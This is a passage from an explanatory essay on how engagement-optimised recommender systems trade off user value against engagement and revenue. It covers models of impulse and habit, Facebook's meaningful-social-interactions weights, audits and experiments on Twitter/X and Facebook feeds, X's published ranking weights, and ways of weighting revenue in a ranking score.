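The early loss matters less when the discount factor γ, which sets the weight of future visits, is higher. The first ten visits make up 1 − γ¹⁰ of the total weight, so the overall loss of engagement is 2.9% when γ is 0.9, 0.43% when it is 0.99 and 0.045% when it is 0.999. A sufficiently patient platform, meaning one with γ close enough to 1, can therefore have almost all the engagement and almost all the utility. In the more general model of Besbes and colleagues, a mixed selection also comes closer to the best possible engagement and utility as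 the platform becomes more patient.

This result is encouraging because the platform never has to measure utility. But it must still know which items are niche, and real tastes don't divide neatly into two types. The method also depends on showing several items at once. An app that plays one full-screen video at a time has no spare slot for experiments, so each one risks losing the viewer.

The example also assumes that fans would settle for something popular. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, contains a model in which some of them would watch nothing instead. In that model, matching these users to the titles that suit them best raises both engagement and utility. Which model applies depends on whether people with unusual tastes currently settle for the hits or leave.

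### Inferring utility from return visits

The timing of users' visits might separate value from impulse even if their behaviour within a session can't. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues object that users in Kleinberg's model either visit or quit, whereas real people visit more or less often depending on how satisfied they are. They assume that a visit driven by impulse makes another visit more likely for a short time, and that a valuable visit has a weaker but longer-lasting effect.

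They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks:

visit rate = μ + the sum, over all past visits, of α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

Here μ is the user's basic rate of visits and s is the time since each past visit. α₁ is the average number of further visits that a visit directly triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the average number it directly triggers through value. Both α₁ and α₂ depend on how well the items shown matched the user's impulsive and reflective tastes. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the two effects fade, and β₁ must be larger than β₂.

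Suppose that time is measured in days and that β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, as in most of the researchers' experiments. An evening of gossip has an α₁ of 0.4 and an α₂ of 0.1, and a cookery lesson has an α₁ of 0.1 and an α₂ of 0.4. Each triggers half a visit on average, so counting return visits would not distinguish them. But immediately afterwards, the gossip raises the visit rate by 1.7 visits a day and the lesson by 0.8. Two days later, the gossip adds 0.014 visits a day and the lesson 0.054, nearly four times as much.

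Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the standard method of fitting such models recovers the true values of all these quantities. The proof assumes that the two effects fade at different speeds, that the items shown are varied enough to reveal every dimension of the user's taste, and that the items shown don't depend on when the user visited before. The last assumption is a serious obstacle, because a personalised recommender uses the user's history to choose items. A platform might get around it by showing some users randomly chosen items.

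The experiments used only simulated data. The researchers generated visits by one artificial user from their own model, then successfully recovered the values they had put in. Ranking items by estimated utility achieved the highest possible score. Ranking by the sum of impulsive and reflective appeal, their stand-in for engagement, achieved about half that score even when the two tastes were only slightly opposed. These experiments test the fitting method and can't show whether real people behave as the model assumes. The method also needed a lot of data. The experiment that varied the fading speeds used about a million visits, which would take one person 280 years at ten visits a day. A platform would have to pool data from similar users, as the researchers suggest.

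The method fails if people also return out of lasting habit. When Agarwal and colleagues made the effects of habit and value fade at the same speed, the error in the estimated tastes was very high. If habit lasted longer than the effect of value, the result would be worse than noise, because the model treats whatever fades more slowly as utility. It would mistake habit for value and recommend the most habit-forming items. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge leaving out long-term addiction. They argue that retention and utility are positively correlated in practice, so return visits should still be a better guide to utility than engagement is, on average.

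### When habit outweighs planning

A game model presented at AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems, does include habit. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, treat the user and the recommender as two players who each learn from their own rewards. The user values each possible action in two ways. Habitual control goes by how rewarding the action has been in the past, while goal-directed control plans ahead, and the user acts on a weighted average:

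value of an action = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

This β is unrelated to the fading speeds above. Suppose opening the app has a habitual value of 10 and a planned value of −5, because the user expects to waste the evening, and doing something else is worth 0. With a β of 0.8, the combined value of opening the app is −2, so the user doesn't open it. With a β of 0.5, it is 2.5, so the user opens the app despite expecting to regret it. Kleinberg's users would never do this, because their system 2 always controls whether they visit.

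Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. In these simulations, a short visit had a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which could have harmful after-effects. When the recommender only maximised engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up choosing short-term rewards over their long-term interests, a state the researchers call "addicted". Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform, so the high engagement came from the users who were harmed most.

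The researchers then added a second module, which was rewarded when users avoided content and penalized when they stayed too long. This reduced addiction, but many users eventually left altogether. Updating both modules after every interaction produced more stable, moderate use. The design is promising, but the simulation defines in advance which states are harmful, and a real platform would first have to find out. The content was also very simple, with only four options in the main experiments and 16 in a larger one.

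### Telling the models apart in a real product

Ordinary logs are not enough to decide between these models. In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) fitted an economic model of addiction to two sets of short-video data, one covering 10,000 volunteers. They found that watching more made the next video more appealing, as the theory predicts. But they measured a video's "utility" as its predicted click rate plus the proportion watched, so a user enjoying a run of good videos could produce the same pattern as one who couldn't stop.

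A short survey after some sessions would be more informative. In Kleinberg's model, satisfaction eventually rises with session length if span exceeds moreishness, and falls if moreishness exceeds span. Satisfaction that rises at first and then falls suggests content that is valuable but hard to put down. Designers can also ask how long people wanted to stay. If they wanted five items and consumed nine, the four extra items equal p/(1 − p), where p is moreishness, so p is 0.8. Reducing unwanted use should not become a target in itself, since people who never open the app have none.

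A/B tests can also help: a change that makes sessions longer but leads fewer people to visit has probably made the content more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest inserting breaks into the feed. People who still want to watch will carry on, so many departures straight after a break are a sign of lost control. Autoplay removes natural breaks, and the types of content that gain most from it are likely to be the most moreish. Another warning sign is more users switching on break reminders as engagement rises. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) looks for similar signs within single interactions, when a user hesitates over an item and then engages with it unwillingly.

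A designer can check for the loss that Besbes and colleagues describe by showing a random group of users niche items beside popular ones. If a minority keeps choosing the niche items and rates them much more highly than the popular ones, while total use hardly changes, the old system was failing to show those users items they valued. If total use also rises, those users had probably been leaving because they found nothing they liked, as in the Netflix model.

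Return visits can help identify habit if the designer randomly varies what people see and follows them for months. A burst of visits that soon fades suggests impulse, and a smaller but lasting increase is consistent with value. If satisfaction falls and people keep coming just as often, habit is a likely explanation, though they may also lack alternatives. Asking them what they would otherwise be doing helps distinguish those two explanations and judge whether keeping them on the platform benefits them.

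## What engagement rewards did in deployed systems

Companies rarely publish the surveys and long experiments that would distinguish these models. Most of the public evidence about deployed systems comes from leaked documents, outside audits and field experiments. This evidence is fairly strong on what engagement rewards promote and how much time people spend, but much weaker on whether those rewards make people more hostile to political opponents or harm their mental health.

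### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and for years they had been writing fewer posts of their own. In January 2018, the company announced that its News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research finding that passively watching video was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected users to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on leaked internal documents, describes a second motive, the company's fear that people would eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

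The new target was a score called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. "Significant" meant roughly five different words or more, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the internal documents. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

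The company had chosen these weights in little more than a month. It asked over 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments, in which some posts were given extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out that the documents don't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

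That gap mattered because an insult earned as many points as a kind reply of the same length. In 2018 a post by the publisher BuzzFeed, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Before any multiplier, 16,000 significant comments earn as many points as 480,000 likes.

By the company's own measures, the change worked for a while. Comments fell more slowly, and in tests that August the change mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Its effect on time spent is less clear. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and Fortune (2018) reported a drop of roughly 5% after feed changes around the time of the announcement. But according to a 2019 internal note quoted by Metz, MSI increased the time people spent looking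 at their feeds during 2018. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

### What Facebook's staff found

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said that their feeds had got worse. According to one memo, people did consider posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy, but Hagey and Horwitz conclude that the rewards for comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

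That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. He had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and websites. This is only a correlation, and a provocative headline could cause both the clicks and the angry comments. Even so, a system that rewarded either would tend to promote provocative headlines.

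Other memos reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. The "downstream MSI" part of the formula boosted posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share.

Rewarding comments can also favour extreme content even when nobody is trying to provoke. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) suggests that people with more extreme views comment more, and that the news they read is also more extreme and sometimes of lower quality. Rewarding comments therefore gives their tastes more influence over what everyone else sees.

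### Changing the weights

Facebook's angry reaction is the clearest case of a company changing one weight and observing the result. In 2017, Facebook made each emoji reaction worth five likes. One employee asked at the time whether this would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, and in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to four likes in 2018 and later to 1.5, then planned to cut it to zero from about October 2020.

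Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post report, says that users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. The leaked findings were published without effect sizes, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that Facebook also valued "love" above a like, and that people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week, compared with 429 million for "angry". Most of the extra points from these two reactions therefore came from "love". But a rare reaction can still strongly affect the few posts that receive most of it.

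Facebook also tried to demote harmful posts by halving their scores. This often failed because a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after the cut. For a penalty to work, the designer has to cap the score or make the penalty grow with it.

Removing downstream MSI met more resistance. In early tests, reducing it for civic and health posts also reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other topics, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to the memo of the meeting, would not launch the change if it reduced MSI much. The company was therefore judging the change by the same measure that staff wanted to correct. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

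The company, now called Meta, rejected the account in these reports. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then the company's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations. He also argued that some proposed fixes involve trade-offs that are worse than the problem. A spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades, and a spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", because the feed had already counted likes, comments and shares. The complaint about cherry-picking has some force, since the public has seen only what the whistleblower Frances Haugen, a former employee, chose to disclose, but Clegg's reply doesn't address the weights.

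Outside researchers can only estimate the effect of Facebook's 2018 ranking change from what happened before and after it. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) uses a time-series model to compare the change with two others, and finds that the 2018 change altered the composition of feeds most. The study suggests that political posts survived the general demotion of pages because they provoke the discussion that the meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric rewarded.

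### An audit of Twitter's ranking

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of everything else that changed, including whom people chose to follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, avoided this problem by comparing two feeds for the same person at the same moment. Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, but also offered a chronological feed of recent posts from followed accounts.

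The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers took the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said what they thought each author was feeling, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

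The table shows the average difference that engagement ranking made, in standard deviations (SD) of the ratings in the chronological feed. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD in anger would make the average tweet in the ranked feed angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the chronological one.

| Rating | Effect of engagement ranking (SD) |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
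| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows show a mixed result. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection of tweets overall, but they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets, even though Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking. Engagement was therefore a poor proxy for stated preference on politics in particular. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, since companies test their algorithms for retention. Instead, it made readers feel more of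 every emotion the survey covered.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a different reward, scoring each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed had fewer tweets by the other political side, and hostility fell almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one largely avoided this problem.

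Half of those 20 tweets had come from the engagement algorithm, so the simulation included few civil posts from political opponents. A real platform might do better. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The audit measured reactions to individual tweets within minutes, so it can't show whether those reactions lasted.

### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

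Meta and outside academics tested lasting effects during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues studied 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part, and gave some of them a chronological feed from October to December. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that those given this feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, adds that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

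On Facebook, the chronological feed nearly halved the share of uncivil content but increased the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. The engagement algorithm had therefore been promoting incivility while limiting content from some untrustworthy sources. After three months, users of the two feeds did not differ significantly in affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other), opinions on issues, knowledge of the news or political participation.

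In a related experiment, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds reduced untrustworthy news from 6.2% to 2.5% and cut time on the platform by about 5%, but did not measurably affect polarisation. In another, cutting content from politically like-minded sources by a third also had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

These experiments are large and careful, but they don't show that engagement ranking leaves politics unchanged. People with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm and reshared. According to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), this spillover violates a basic assumption of randomised trials, that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. The experiments also ran for three months around a presidential election, when it is difficult to change anyone's mind. The project's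 independent observer, Michael Wagner, judged the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiments only took the algorithm away from people who had already been using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested turning it on for people who had not. In summer 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed for seven weeks, either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before.

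For users who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 SD and shifted their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who were switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for users who started with it on had no significant effect on their views. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party loyalty.

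The accounts people followed help to explain the difference. The algorithm led its new users to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that these users' chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Much of the algorithm's influence may therefore remain when someone who has used it for years turns it off, which could explain why the 2020 experiments found so little effect. The experiment can't rule out that people who choose a chronological feed are easier to influence in this way.

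A browser extension recorded what each feed showed to several hundred of the participants:

| | Algorithmic feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 13,212 | 2,781 |
| Posts by entertainment accounts | 51.6% | 42.4% |
| Posts by political activists | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| Posts by news outlets | 11.3% | 26.7% |
| Conservative posts | 17.1% | 14.6% |
| Liberal posts | 33.0% | 32.0% |

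This matches the Twitter audit's finding that engagement ranking favours partisan material. It is less clear that the reward for engagement caused the conservative tilt, because the two feeds also differ in another way: only the algorithmic one includes accounts the user doesn't follow. Gauthier and colleagues also say that results on X may depend on its owner's preferences, but they cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners.

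Even the effect on engagement may vary with events. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed, assuming that people follow the accounts they retweeted the month before. In the simulation, engagement rose in about a third of the months. A simulation built on retweets is much weaker evidence than an experiment, but the experiments each covered only a few weeks or months.

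### Polarisation and mental health

Researchers have reduced affective polarisation by moving specific posts in a feed instead of switching off the ranking. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down people's feeds on X. Moving them down for ten days reduced polarisation by 2.1 degrees on a 100-point scale.

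Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives. For example, one alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting or outraged ones down, and another added news from credible outlets. Together, the alternatives reduced the gap in people's warmth towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The effect was only 0.027 SD on the full index of polarisation, but the gap in warmth has been growing by an average of 0.6 degrees a year. The browser extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used their phones saw the alternative rankings only part of the time.

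Engagement changed little. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. But participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences, so a feed that is better for relations between parties may be a little less pleasant to read.

These results need not contradict the 2020 experiments. A chronological feed removes the good effects of ranking along with the bad, and on Facebook it reduced uncivil content but increased content from unreliable sources. The surveys may also be too general to detect some effects. Tech Policy Press describes an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm had no effect on general ratings of meaningfulness and well-being. The study's researchers recommended instead asking people how often they had particular experiences with content, because those experiences could add up over time.

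The evidence on mental health has the same problem. Neither seven weeks on a different X feed nor six months of the alternative rankings measurably changed people's well-being. Stray, Baker and colleagues cite research that linked using Twitter to lower short-term well-being, but this was a correlation, and people may open the app because they already feel low. The two experiments compared one feed with another rather than with no feed, and their participants were adults, so they can't settle the claims about harm to minors that have reached the courts.

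### How creators adapt

All these experiments affected only some users, so publishers and politicians had little reason to change what they posted. Changing the reward for everyone gives them that reason. Peretti told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". According to an April 2019 Facebook report, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the 2018 change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the company that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but "you use what works".

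Politicians have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own behaviour, and there were other causes. A digital security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* offers some evidence that doesn't rely on testimony. After Facebook began favouring friends and family in June 2016, pages posted more political content, both in total and as a share of their output. The study tries to adjust for other influences, but the US presidential election five months later may still explain some of the increase.

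If creators respond to a reward, experiments on individual users will underestimate its effect. Suppose that 20% of posts are angry, and that a new ranking makes an angry post twice as likely to appear as a calm one. Angry posts then fill a third of the feed (0.2 × 2 = 0.4, out of 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2). Creators respond by making 40% of their posts angry, which raises the angry share of the feed to 57% (0.8 out of 1.4). A researcher who then moves a few users to a chronological feed will see the angry share of their feed fall from 57% to 40%, and will attribute 17 percentage points to the ranking. The full effect is 37 points, because the feed was 20% angry before the change.

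Stray, Baker and colleagues expect their alternative rankings to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because creators would then have a reason to write the posts these rankings favour. Creators would also have a reason to write posts that merely look compassionate or well reasoned to the scoring software.

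## Combining behaviour and revenue into one score

Facebook's points for comments and angry reactions were weights in a ranking score, and any platform that predicts more than one action has to choose weights like them. Relying on a single action would be worse, because a system that predicts only likes learns nothing from people who read without tapping anything, and one that predicts only clicks picks video A from the earlier example. Most companies also have to decide where to include revenue.

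Only the ratios between the weights affect the order of the feed, since doubling every weight just doubles every score. If a reply has ten times the weight of a like, one extra percentage point of reply probability raises the score as much as ten extra points of like probability.

### Negative weights and rare actions

A person can reply to a post and still wish they had never seen it, so designers give negative weights to actions such as hiding or reporting a post. These weights have to be large because the actions are rare, and each term (the weight times the probability) affects the ranking through how much it varies between candidates. Suppose the chance of a like ranges from 2% to 10% across the candidate posts, and the chance of a report from 0.001% to 0.02%. In August 2026, X gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. With those weights, the like term varies by 0.04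 and the report term by about 0.044, so they influence the order about equally. With a weight of −0.5, the report term would vary by less than 0.0001 and would almost never change the order.

X's developers gave the same reason in a note they added to the code. They wrote that a viewer is on average more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). Reports therefore subtract, on average, less than half of what likes add, even though a report has 468 times the weight of a like.

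Large weights also magnify errors. If the model puts the chance of a report at 0.03% when it is really 0.01%, the error lowers the post's score by about 0.047, as much as a nine-percentage-point rise in the chance of a like would add. Such errors are likely, because rare events give a model few examples to learn from. One remedy is to use a more common sign of dislike. Wang and colleagues penalise Pinterest items that people open and leave within a second. These quick exits are about as common as saves, and people who make them are more likely to end their session. They are more ambiguous than reports, though, since some people leave because they have seen what they wanted.

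A small weight can still add a lot to the score when it multiplies a quantity that isn't a probability. X's August weights gave 0.004 points for each second a viewer was expected to spend on a post, so ten seconds would add 0.04 points, more than the 0.025 from a 5% chance of a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

Negative totals can also cause problems when a later step multiplies them. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the account that posted it. This lowers a positive score but would raise a negative one, for example from −0.4 to −0.3. X's code avoids this by first moving all negative scores into a narrow range just above zero, keeping them in the same order.

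### The weights that Twitter and X have published

Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, said the code lacked key parameters, but an accompanying file did give weights. A like counted half as much as a repost, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75. Twitter later replaced these weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new ones as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, which is half the reply's original weight.

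*Engagement Weight Calculator*, one programmer's reading of the code, scores a hypothetical post. A 20% chance of a like adds 0.1 points, and a 5% chance of a reply adds 0.675. A 1% chance of a reply that the post's author answers adds 0.75, so the least likely of the three actions adds the most to the score.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* praised Twitter for weighting negative feedback heavily and for apparently not predicting whether people would pause over a post, because rewarding pauses promotes things that people can't help staring at. X's August 2026 weights, however, do reward viewing time. In October, Elon Musk said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

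X's code release of May 2026 included the formula but not the numbers. The company boasted of having removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning the inputs that engineers design for a model. But Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter, found that the code still contained a weighted sum of 22 actions, tuned by engineers. On 13 August, X published the weights themselves, and it has updated them since. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, gives the figures for early December:

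| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, December 2026 | Ratio to a like, August | Ratio to a like, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Send in a private message | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7.1 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 | −62 | −44 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | −86 | −79 |
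| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 | −118 | −83 |
| Report | −234 | −234 | −468 | −331 |

As Mick says, "not interested" now carries a larger penalty than before compared with most other actions. But the weight of a like has risen by even more, so "not interested" counts for slightly less against likes than it did in August. The weights are also a poor guide to how serious X considers each action. In the table, a block has a smaller weight than a mute, but outsiders can't say which has more influence on the feed without knowing how often people do each.

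Some weights depend on context. X raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 20 when the post is original and its author and the viewer follow each other. Like Facebook's bonus for interactions between close friends, the increase is the same for angry and kind replies. X has also begun to label posts written to attract replies. According to Mick, the label is described in X's code as removing the reply term from the post's score, but this can't be confirmed because the last switch isn't public.

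*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists the trained parameters of the live model and the advertising auction among the things X has withheld. Without those parameters, nobody outside X can calculate the probabilities that the published weights multiply. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* objected that more and more of the decisions happen inside such models. Several commenters under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* pointed out that outsiders also can't check whether X runs the code it publishes.

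### Choosing weights by judgment or by search

Most published weights seem to be set by judgment. Engineers pick plausible numbers, test them on some users and adjust. Mick's record of the "not interested" weight fits this pattern. Between August and mid-October it went from −43.2 to −47.52 and then −52.272, two steps of exactly 10%, and the latest change was 5%. Judgment is quick, and it lets a company act on values that no metric captures, for example by deciding that reports should count heavily even if this reduces use. But few people have reliable intuitions about how many likes a copied link is worth. It also matters which types of engagement the weights favour. A study of X described in 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) links the ragebait in the feed to differences between the types of engagement that the algorithm rewards.

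A company can instead search for weights automatically. It gives different groups of users different sets of weights, measures an outcome such as visits per week, and fits a statistical model of how the outcome depends on the weights. The company then uses the model to estimate results for untested sets and choose which to try next. It needs these estimates because there are too many combinations to test. With 22 actions and one weight fixed as the unit, 21 weights remain to be chosen, and testing just three values of each in every combination would take more than ten billion groups.

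If such a search uses time spent as its outcome, it will find the weights that keep people longest, including any that work through moreishness. Retention would be a better outcome, but in the earlier example a single retention test needed 1.8 million users per arm and took a month, so twenty rounds would take almost two years. Noise can also produce a false winner. If a company tests twenty equally good sets of weights, the apparent best will on average look about 1.9 standard errors better than the typical one, so the company should retest it on new users before believing the gain.

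### Inferring value from behaviour

Both approaches set weights without first defining what the score is meant to measure. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) starts with that definition. Its method draws on measurement theory, the study of how to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. The designer defines "value", then treats it as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that influences what people do. The designer can then infer value from people's behaviour, much as an examiner infers a student's ability from a set of answers.

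Behaviour alone doesn't show which actions indicate that people value a post. If people who reply to a post also tend to click on it, they may have valued it or been annoyed by it. The designer therefore needs one signal, called an anchor, whose relation to value is known. A request to see less of something is a natural choice, since people seldom make it about things they value.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose nobody asks to see less of a post they valued, and that among the posts people didn't value, those who make the request like and reply as often as those who don't. The posts that drew a request then show how people behave when they don't value something. Suppose people like 1% of those posts but 5% of all posts, and that a small survey shows they value 40% of all posts. If x is the chance that someone likes a post they value, then:

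0.05 = 0.4x + 0.6 × 0.01, so x = 0.11

People are therefore 11 times as likely to like a post they value as one they don't. They like five of every 100 posts shown and value 4.4 of those five, so a liked post has an 88% chance of being one they value. If people reply to 2% of all posts and also to 2% of the posts that drew a request, the same calculation gives a 2% chance of replying to a post they value. A reply is then no evidence of value and should get no weight, however engaging replies may be. In this way, the designer can use all the recorded behaviour to estimate the chance that each past recommendation was valuable, and train the ranking model to predict that chance.

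The result depends heavily on the anchor. People who ask for less of something may behave differently from everyone else, and some may ask because they have seen enough of something they like. In the example, if a tenth of the requests concerned posts that people valued, the 1% figure would no longer describe unvalued posts, and the error would carry into every later step. Milli, Belli and Hardt applied their method to millions of Twitter users, but evaluated it qualitatively, by asking how well its results matched their idea of value. This is evidence that the method can run on a large platform, but it doesn't show that users were better off.

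### Revenue as a term in the score

A company can include revenue by adding it to the score with its own weight, λ (lambda):

score = satisfied clicks + λ × revenue

Suppose the three videos from the earlier example earn 0.12 cents per showing for A, 0.16 for B and 0.09 for C. Their scores are then:

| Video | Satisfied clicks per showing | Revenue per showing (cents) | Score if λ = 0.05 | Score if λ = 0.1 |
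|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.036 | 0.12 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| B | 0.048 | 0.16 | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| C | 0.054 | 0.09 | 0.0585 | 0.063 |

C gets 0.006 more satisfied clicks than B, and B earns 0.07 cents more than C. They tie when 0.07λ = 0.006, or λ ≈ 0.086. C ranks first when λ is below that value, and B when it is above. A never ranks first, because B gets more satisfied clicks and earns more.

B and C tie when a satisfied click is valued at about 11.7 cents, because over a thousand showings, replacing C with B loses six satisfied clicks and gains 70 cents. Choosing λ means deciding whether that trade is worthwhile. A product manager with no opinion on whether λ should be 0.05 or 0.1 may well have one on whether 12 cents is worth losing a satisfied click.

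X's published score has no revenue term. But revenue can still affect the order of posts, because X inserts adverts after the ranking and may move ordinary posts so that adverts appear only beside suitable ones.

### Revenue as a floor

Alternatively, the company can set a minimum for revenue and maximise satisfied clicks subject to meeting it. If the minimum is 90 cents per thousand showings or less, showing only C meets it. At 125 cents, the best option is to show B and C half the time each, which produces 51 satisfied clicks instead of the 54 from C alone. Raising the minimum by another 7 cents requires showing B 60% of the time, which loses a further 0.6 satisfied clicks. Each extra cent therefore reduces satisfied clicks by 0.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.086, the same figure as before.

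This is no coincidence. The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier to the floor and maximises:

satisfied clicks + λ × (revenue − floor)

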